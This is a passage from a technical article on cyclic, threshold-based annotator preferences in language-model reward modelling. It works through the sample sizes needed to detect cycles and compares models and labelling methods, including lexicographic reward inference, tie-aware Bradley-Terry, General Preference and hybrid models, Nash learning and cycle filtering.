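Filler items can disguise repeated gambles, which look much alike, but people remember text more easily. Most repeats would therefore need new prompts with the same pattern of errors and clarity. A few exact repeats, weeks apart, would show whether an annotator's choices on the same answers are stable.

The researchers should record their predicted cycles before the main sessions. Otherwise, they could choose the attribute order afterwards to match the cycles they found.

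The number of repeats depends on how strong the preferences are. The table gives rough figures for telling a choice rate from 50%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The last column is larger because a cycle requires a majority on each of three pairs:

| True choice rate | Repeats for an 80% chance of detecting one majority | Repeats per pair for an 80% chance of detecting all three |
|---|---|---|
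| 55% | 620 | 960 |
| 60% | 150 | 240 |
| 75% | 23 | 34 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |

Telling a 60% choice rate from 50% takes about 150 repeats of a single pair, or about 190 with a two-sided test. Tversky's 20 repeats are far too few, since someone guessing would choose a given gamble at least 12 times out of 20 about a quarter of the time. Counting majority cycles without testing the rates doesn't solve the problem, because an annotator with no preference on any of three pairs would still produce a cycle a quarter of the time, however many repeats there are, provided no pair ends in a tie.

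One annotator would have to make about 720 choices on just three pairs to establish a cycle of 60% majorities. With the 75% majorities expected at a spacing of two just noticeable differences, the annotator would need 34 repeats of all ten pairs, or 340 choices. At three minutes each, those 340 choices would take 17 hours per annotator, excluding filler items and the second set.

Combining pairs with the same gap would reduce the work. The five answers include four neighbouring pairs, so 20 repeats of each give 80 choices, enough to detect an average preference of about 64% for the clearer answer. This would test whether the preference changes with the gap, but would not establish a cycle among any three particular answers.

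Researchers could first run an easier check on the 510 complete triads from lawyers that Yang and colleagues published. If about 113 of them are cyclic, as the earlier estimate for random error suggests, random error should send roughly half in each direction. Finding at least 66 in the direction that a threshold rule predicts would then be unusual, although triads from the same lawyer are not fully independent. A more even split would reveal little about threshold rules in general, because the better outputs were meant to be better in every respect.

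## Models and labelling methods that handle thresholds and cycles

A developer who finds threshold cycles in a dataset has alternatives to a Bradley-Terry model, which would compromise between the conflicting labels. Some models build in the threshold rule or can represent any cycle, and some labelling methods record more than which response won. Other methods remove the cycles before training. The choice matters most if the cycles come from a real priority among attributes, because several of these methods would discard that priority along with the cycles.

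### A reward model with thresholds

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) introduced the model closest to the rule, lexicographically-ordered reward inference (LORI). LORI gives each option several scores in order of priority, and it learns the scores, their order and their thresholds from the choices alone. HERON, discussed earlier, needs a person to name and rank the attributes.

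For the first score r₁, with threshold ε₁, the chance that A seems significantly better than B is:

P₁(A better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α₁(r₁(A) − r₁(B) − ε₁)))

Swapping A and B gives P₁(B better), and the remaining probability is the chance of no significant difference:

P₁(no difference) = 1 − P₁(A better) − P₁(B better)

The number α₁ sets how consistent the judge is. A difference exactly equal to the threshold counts as significant half the time, and a large α₁ makes the change around that point abrupt. With two scores, the second matters only when the first shows no significant difference:

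P(A over B) = P₁(A better) + P₁(no difference) × P₂(A better)

With a single score and a threshold of zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model. A single score with a positive threshold behaves like a semiorder and cannot produce a majority cycle, but two scores can. Hüyük and colleagues show this with three options, named below by their order on the first score. Both thresholds and both values of α are 1:

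| Option | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.6 | 2 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.6 | −2 |

When Low is compared with Middle, Low wins on the first score with probability 0.168, Middle wins with probability 0.401, and there is no significant difference with probability 0.431. In that last case, Low wins on the second score with probability 0.731. Low therefore beats Middle with probability 0.168 + 0.431 × 0.731 = 0.483. The score differences between Middle and High are the same, so Middle also beats High with probability 0.483. High beats Low with probability 0.552.

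Two of the three probabilities do not exceed one half, although Hüyük and colleagues state that all three do. They fall short because LORI can leave a choice undecided. Middle beats Low only 42% of the time, and in the other 10% of cases neither score differs significantly. If the judge tosses a coin in those cases, as Hüyük and colleagues do in their simulations, the probabilities become 53%, 53% and 56%. These form a majority cycle, so their conclusion holds once the coin toss is added.

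The cycle is weak because the judge in this example is very inconsistent. The sum in the triangle inequality is 0.62, so a mixture of transitive rankings could produce the same rates. Raising both values of α to 5 changes the three probabilities to 88%, 88% and 73%. The sum is then 1.49, and no mixture of transitive rankings can produce those rates.

Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment. The clinicians aimed first to keep a patient's average white blood cell count above five, and second to shrink the tumour. LORI's own formulas generated 1,000 comparisons for training. On 1,000 new comparisons, LORI predicted 92.4% of the choices, while a model with one score predicted 89.1%. Treatment plans trained on LORI's scores beat the clinicians' plans in 71.5% of comparisons, while plans trained on the single score did so in 65.7%.

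This shows that LORI can recover a threshold rule from choices that follow its assumptions, but the result may depend little on cycles. The first score was capped at five, so all patients with a higher average tied exactly on that score, and exact ties are transitive.

The second application used real decisions about who received donated livers in the United States in 2019, with about 2.45 million comparisons between patients. *Benefit* was the number of days a transplant would add to a patient's life, and *need* reflected how soon the patient would die without one. LORI learned these two scores:

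- First score = 0.0001 × benefit + 0.0139 × need, with a threshold of 0.8944
- Second score = 0.0562 × benefit + 0.0002 × need, with a threshold of 1.8830

Need therefore comes first, and dividing 0.8944 by 0.0139 gives a threshold of about 64 days. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no difference in benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. In the fitted model, however, this is only a tendency. If benefit strongly favours the other patient, the needier one has just over a 50% chance of being preferred when the difference in need is 65 days, and about a 71% chance when it is 130 days.

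These scores also imply cycles, although Hüyük and colleagues do not mention them. For three patients whose need rises in steps of 40 days while their benefit falls in steps of 100 days, the model gives a 58% probability that the first is preferred to the second, 58% that the second is preferred to the third, and 55% that the third is preferred to the first. The priority may not be any one person's, because the allocation system offers a liver to the sickest patients first, and clinicians can then decline it in the hope of a more suitable one.

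Both applications are in healthcare, but the method could also be used for language models. A reward model would need two or more outputs instead of one, and ordinary gradient descent could fit the scores and thresholds together. The developer would need comparisons on both sides of the threshold and would have to keep the number of scores small. Manzini and Mariotti showed that a threshold rule with enough attributes can reproduce any pattern of choices, so a good fit with many scores would be weak evidence of how annotators decide.

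### Recording ties and degrees of preference

The Bradley-Terry model itself can include a threshold if annotators may declare ties. Rao and Kupper proposed this extension in 1967, and Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + λ exp(r(B)))

Here λ is at least 1, and the probability of a tie is one minus the sum of the two win probabilities. If λ is 3 and the scores are equal, each response wins 25% of the time and half the comparisons are ties. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) shows that the formula is a logistic function of r(A) − r(B) − log λ. This is LORI's formula for one score, with α equal to 1 and a threshold of log λ.

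An annotator who judges by one attribute, such as correctness, and must always pick a winner sometimes produces a cycle by guessing on close pairs. If ties are allowed, the same annotator records that A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. These labels contain no cycle of strict preferences, and one score per response can describe them. For example, if neighbouring responses have scores two points apart and the threshold is 3, the Rao-Kupper model predicts a tie in 72% of comparisons between neighbours and a win for A in 73% of comparisons with C.

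Liu and colleagues object that the Rao-Kupper model is unnecessarily complicated for reward modelling. It adds a parameter that developers must tune, it covers only three possible answers, and a reward model does not need to predict how often people will call a tie. They instead keep the Bradley-Terry model and give each label a number z between 0 and 1:

loss = −z log P(A over B) − (1 − z) log P(B over A)

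A win for A has z = 1, a tie has z = 0.5, and "slightly better" might have z = 0.75. A tie therefore pulls the two scores together. For the annotator who looks only at correctness, the fitted scores rank A above B above C, with predicted win rates of 68% for A over B, 68% for B over C, and 82% for A over C. Forced choices would give the same scores with enough comparisons, because the coin tosses average out, but a tie label gives that average in one comparison. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if each type of label is right on average, finer labels leave the expected loss unchanged but make overfitting less likely.

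They tested the method on 80,000 existing comparisons, using a large reward model to generate new labels at different levels of detail. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better response:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Better, tied or worse | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
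| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties brought most of the improvement. A second experiment fixed the number of comparisons and varied the share of ties from none to 75%. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no consistent trend, but the predicted probabilities came much closer to those of the large reward model, so the ties mainly prevented overconfidence. Because the large reward model gives each response a single score, neither experiment tested what happens when annotators have cyclic preferences.

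A tie option would not remove a true threshold cycle, because the annotator in the vaccine example is never indifferent overall. Recording the strength of each preference could help more. Suppose the annotator calls B slightly better than A and C slightly better than B, because each pair differs only in clarity, but calls A clearly better than C. With z = 0.75 for a slight preference and z = 1 for a clear one, A's total is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, B's is 1 and C's is 0.75. The reward model therefore ranks A first and C last, which respects the priority on correctness, but it still gets both close pairs wrong.

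This depends on how annotators use the scale. If they reported strong preferences on the close pairs because of large differences in clarity, and a slight preference for A over C, the ranking would be reversed. Liu and colleagues suggest defining the terms in the annotation guidelines, so that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Their experiments used model-generated labels, so they do not show whether people can follow such a definition.

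A more direct approach is to ask annotators about each attribute separately and allow ties. The vaccine annotator would then record that A and B are equally correct and B is clearer, while A is more correct than C. These labels show where the threshold lies and which attribute settled each comparison. This method requires several judgments per pair, and the developer still needs an overall choice to learn which attribute takes priority.

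### Models that can represent any cycle

A developer who does not know the relevant attributes can use a model that allows cycles of any kind. The simplest such model takes both responses as input together and predicts which one people prefer. Comparing every pair among K responses is slow because the number of model runs grows with K². The prediction can also depend on which response comes first.

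The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids both problems. It processes each response once and gives it a vector, a list of numbers, instead of a single score. In two dimensions, if A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), the log odds of preferring A are:

s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the same response wins in either order. If both vectors have length 1, they are points on a circle, and s is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. So each response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to the rest.

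The three vaccine explanations fit on such a circle, with C at 0°, B at 120° and A at 240°. Each explanation beats the one 120° ahead of it, so C beats B, B beats A and A beats C. The sine of 120° is 0.87, which gives each preference a probability of 70%. The model can also multiply the log odds by a factor that depends on the prompt, which allows stronger preferences.

The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which every response has a vector (r, 1), so the formula becomes r(A) − r(B). Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with enough dimensions, their model can match any set of choice rates. But a developer has to fix the number of dimensions in advance, and two are not always enough.

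*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that two dimensions are too few to represent three responses that form a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. On a circle, the fourth response can beat the others only if all three lie less than half a turn ahead of it. But responses within the same half-turn cannot form a cycle, because each beats all those further ahead.

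Threshold rules can produce this pattern. In the earlier example of five responses and a one-step threshold, e beats a, b and c, which form a cycle among themselves. A two-dimensional General Preference Model cannot represent those labels, although the annotator's rule is simple.

Huang and colleagues also claim that, for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle makes a dominant response impossible to represent. Their proof of this claim is incomplete because it fixes the vectors of the responses in the cycle. With four or more dimensions, different vectors that use only two dimensions can produce the same preferences, leaving the other dimensions free for the dominant response.

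Their solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary reward to the cyclic formula:

s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

This is the same split as in the Hodge decomposition. The cyclic part has a maximum size, so a dominant response always wins if its reward is large enough.

The hybrid model can represent the five-response example with only a two-dimensional cyclic part. Let the reward rise by 1 with each step from a to e, turn each response's vector a quarter-turn further anticlockwise than the last, and multiply the cyclic part by 2. The table gives the result from the point of view of the response that is higher on the first attribute:

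| Steps apart | Reward difference | Cyclic part | Log odds | Chance that the higher response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 27% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 99% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 98% |

The predicted majority matches the annotator's choice on all ten pairs, whereas the Bradley-Terry model got only six right. The hybrid model reproduces the priority, but its vectors don't show that correctness comes first or how large a difference must be to count. LORI's scores and thresholds are easier to check against what annotators say they are doing.

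### Why the benchmarks reveal little about cycles

Models that can represent cycles have a clear advantage on artificial data. Zhang and colleagues trained the General Preference Model and Bradley-Terry models on four datasets of cycles, made by switching the criterion between pairs. The General Preference Model predicted all the labels correctly, while the Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50% and 63% of them. A Bradley-Terry model could have reached at most 67%, because a single score can match only two of the three labels in a cyclic triad.

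Huang and colleagues added a dominant response to such cycles. The hybrid model learned to recognise the dominant response faster than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy.

The gains on ordinary preference data are much smaller. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench 2, for models that Huang and colleagues trained on the same 80,000 comparisons:

| Model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
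|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, 2 dimensions | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, 4 dimensions | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Hybrid, with a 2-dimensional cyclic part | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Hybrid, with a 4-dimensional cyclic part | 57.1% | 70.7% |

The hybrid model did best, but its lead is about as large as the effect of minor design changes. For example, no longer fixing the length of the vectors lowered one Llama version's accuracy by 1.0 point and raised another's by 0.6. Huang and colleagues single out the benchmark's Ties category, in which several answers are equally valid. Each question in that category is worth about one percentage point, so the best Llama hybrid, at 74.5%, beat Bradley-Terry, at 73.5%, by a single question.

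RewardBench 2 cannot detect cyclic preferences, so these small gains do not show that cycles are rare. The benchmark asks a model to pick a correct answer from four candidates. A correct answer should beat every incorrect one, so a model that gives each answer a single score could in principle get every question right. Representing people's cyclic preferences, even perfectly, would therefore give a model no advantage on this benchmark.

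The training data raise a similar problem, because each record has only one pair of responses. A cyclic model could still learn a threshold rule by combining evidence across prompts, for example that clarity decides when two answers are about equally correct and correctness decides otherwise. But nobody has shown that these comparisons follow such a rule, and the hybrid model's improvement could come from its extra parameters.

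The size of the learned cyclic part also does not measure how cyclic the preferences are, because the reward and cyclic parts separate cleanly only if the vectors average zero. In one of Huang and colleagues' trained models, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part probably included some of the overall ranking. A better test would be whether the model predicts individual annotators' cycles in held-out comparisons.

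### Training a language model when no response wins

When preferences are cyclic, there may be no best response to train a model towards with reinforcement learning. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) instead treats training as a game in which two language models answer the same prompt and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no rival can beat more than half the time.

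The equilibrium can be a mixture of responses. In an example by Munos and colleagues, three groups of people judge responses 1, 2 and 3. Each group has one firm preference and is indifferent between the other pairs. With group sizes of 30%, 35% and 35%, the choice rates are:

| Comparison | Group with a firm preference | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | First group (30%) | 65% |
| 1 over 3 | Second group (35%) | 67.5% |
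| 3 over 2 | Third group (35%) | 67.5% |

A Bradley-Terry model gives response 1 the highest reward because its win rates have the largest sum. A language model trained only to maximise that reward would always write response 1, although 65% of people prefer response 2 to it. In the equilibrium, responses 1 and 2 each appear 35% of the time, and response 3 appears 30% of the time. A small change in the group sizes would shift these shares slightly, but it could change which response has the highest reward.

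To approach the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues sample one response from the language model and a competing one from a blend of the model's current and original versions. A preference model compares the two, and they train the language model on the result. Because the preference model takes both responses as input, its predictions depend much less than a reward model's on which pairs the developer sampled. This addresses the earlier problem in which changing the mix of pairs reversed the learned ranking.

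A mixture makes sense when it reflects disagreement between people, but less so when a cycle comes from one person's priorities. For the vaccine explanations, the equilibrium uses each response a third of the time. The language model would therefore write the explanation with two slips in a third of its answers, although the annotator always rejects it in favour of the one with no slips. In the five-response example, the equilibrium is an equal mixture of c, d and e, while the Bradley-Terry model gives d and e the same top reward and c a lower one.

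If correctness comes first, a developer might instead keep the responses within one threshold of the most correct and choose the clearest of them. This rule selects d in the five-response example and B among the vaccine explanations. It never selects a response that is less correct than the best one by a margin the annotator considers important. However, the developer must know which criterion comes first and how large the threshold is, and a general cyclic model does not provide this information.

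Huang and colleagues' training results also give little reason to emphasise cycles. Their method runs a similar game for three rounds and changes the weights of the hybrid model's two parts between rounds. The standard schedule gives the cyclic part no weight in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the reward part's weight stays above 1.5. With Llama as the preference model, this schedule had a length-adjusted win rate of 41.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 40.6% when both parts had equal weight and 38.7% when training started with the cyclic part. Language models judged these comparisons, so the results may not reflect what people prefer.

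Answer length also complicates the earlier results. When Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with their 8-billion-parameter General Preference Model, its answers after three rounds averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 when they used a Bradley-Terry model. Training with the General Preference Model gave a higher raw win rate (41.5% against 38.6%) but a lower length-adjusted win rate (39.0% against 40.4%).

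### Removing cycles from the data

Some researchers treat cycles as a sign of bad labels and delete them. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models that judge other models' answers. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared responses from 14 language models in pairs, and Yu and colleagues used its verdicts to train a smaller judge. Their filter works as follows:

1. Show each pair to the judge in both orders, and count it as a tie if the verdict changes.
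2. Find groups of responses that cycles connect, so that a chain of wins or ties leads from any response in the group to any other and back.
3. Rank the responses in each group by their number of wins, treating equal numbers as ties.
4. Delete the verdicts that contradict this ranking.

The filter removed about 20% of the data. On average, 64.3% of responses were in such groups when the smaller judge was trained on all the data, compared with 50.5% when it was trained on the filtered data. Deleting a random 20% instead had little effect. Filtering raised agreement with human annotators only slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1%.

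These percentages are not rates of cyclic triads, because a single long cycle can put every response to a question in the same group. The measure also counts the intransitive ties of a semiorder, even though a semiorder contains no cycle of strict preferences.

For labels that follow a priority rule, the filter can do more harm than good. The table applies it to the five-response example, in which a to e rise on the first attribute and fall on the second:

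| Threshold | Labels deleted | What the remaining labels show |
|---|---|---|
| One step | The four neighbouring pairs | The first attribute decides every pair |
| Two steps | All ten | Nothing |
| Three steps | a and b, d and e, a and e | The second attribute decides every pair |

With a one-step threshold, the filter deletes every label decided by clarity, so a reward model trained on the rest would learn that correctness matters but learn nothing about clarity. With a three-step threshold, the filter deletes the only label decided by correctness, the annotator's highest priority, so the remaining labels suggest that the annotator cares only about clarity. The filtered labels are transitive in both cases.

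The improvement in human agreement does not rule out such a loss, because Yu and colleagues measured it on about 650 questions with two responses each, too few for the human labels to contain a cycle. Their filter is reasonable when cycles come from careless or biased verdicts, and its order-swapping step catches one common source of cycles. Before applying the filter to human labels, a developer could ask the annotators to repeat the comparisons marked for deletion and keep the labels that stay the same.
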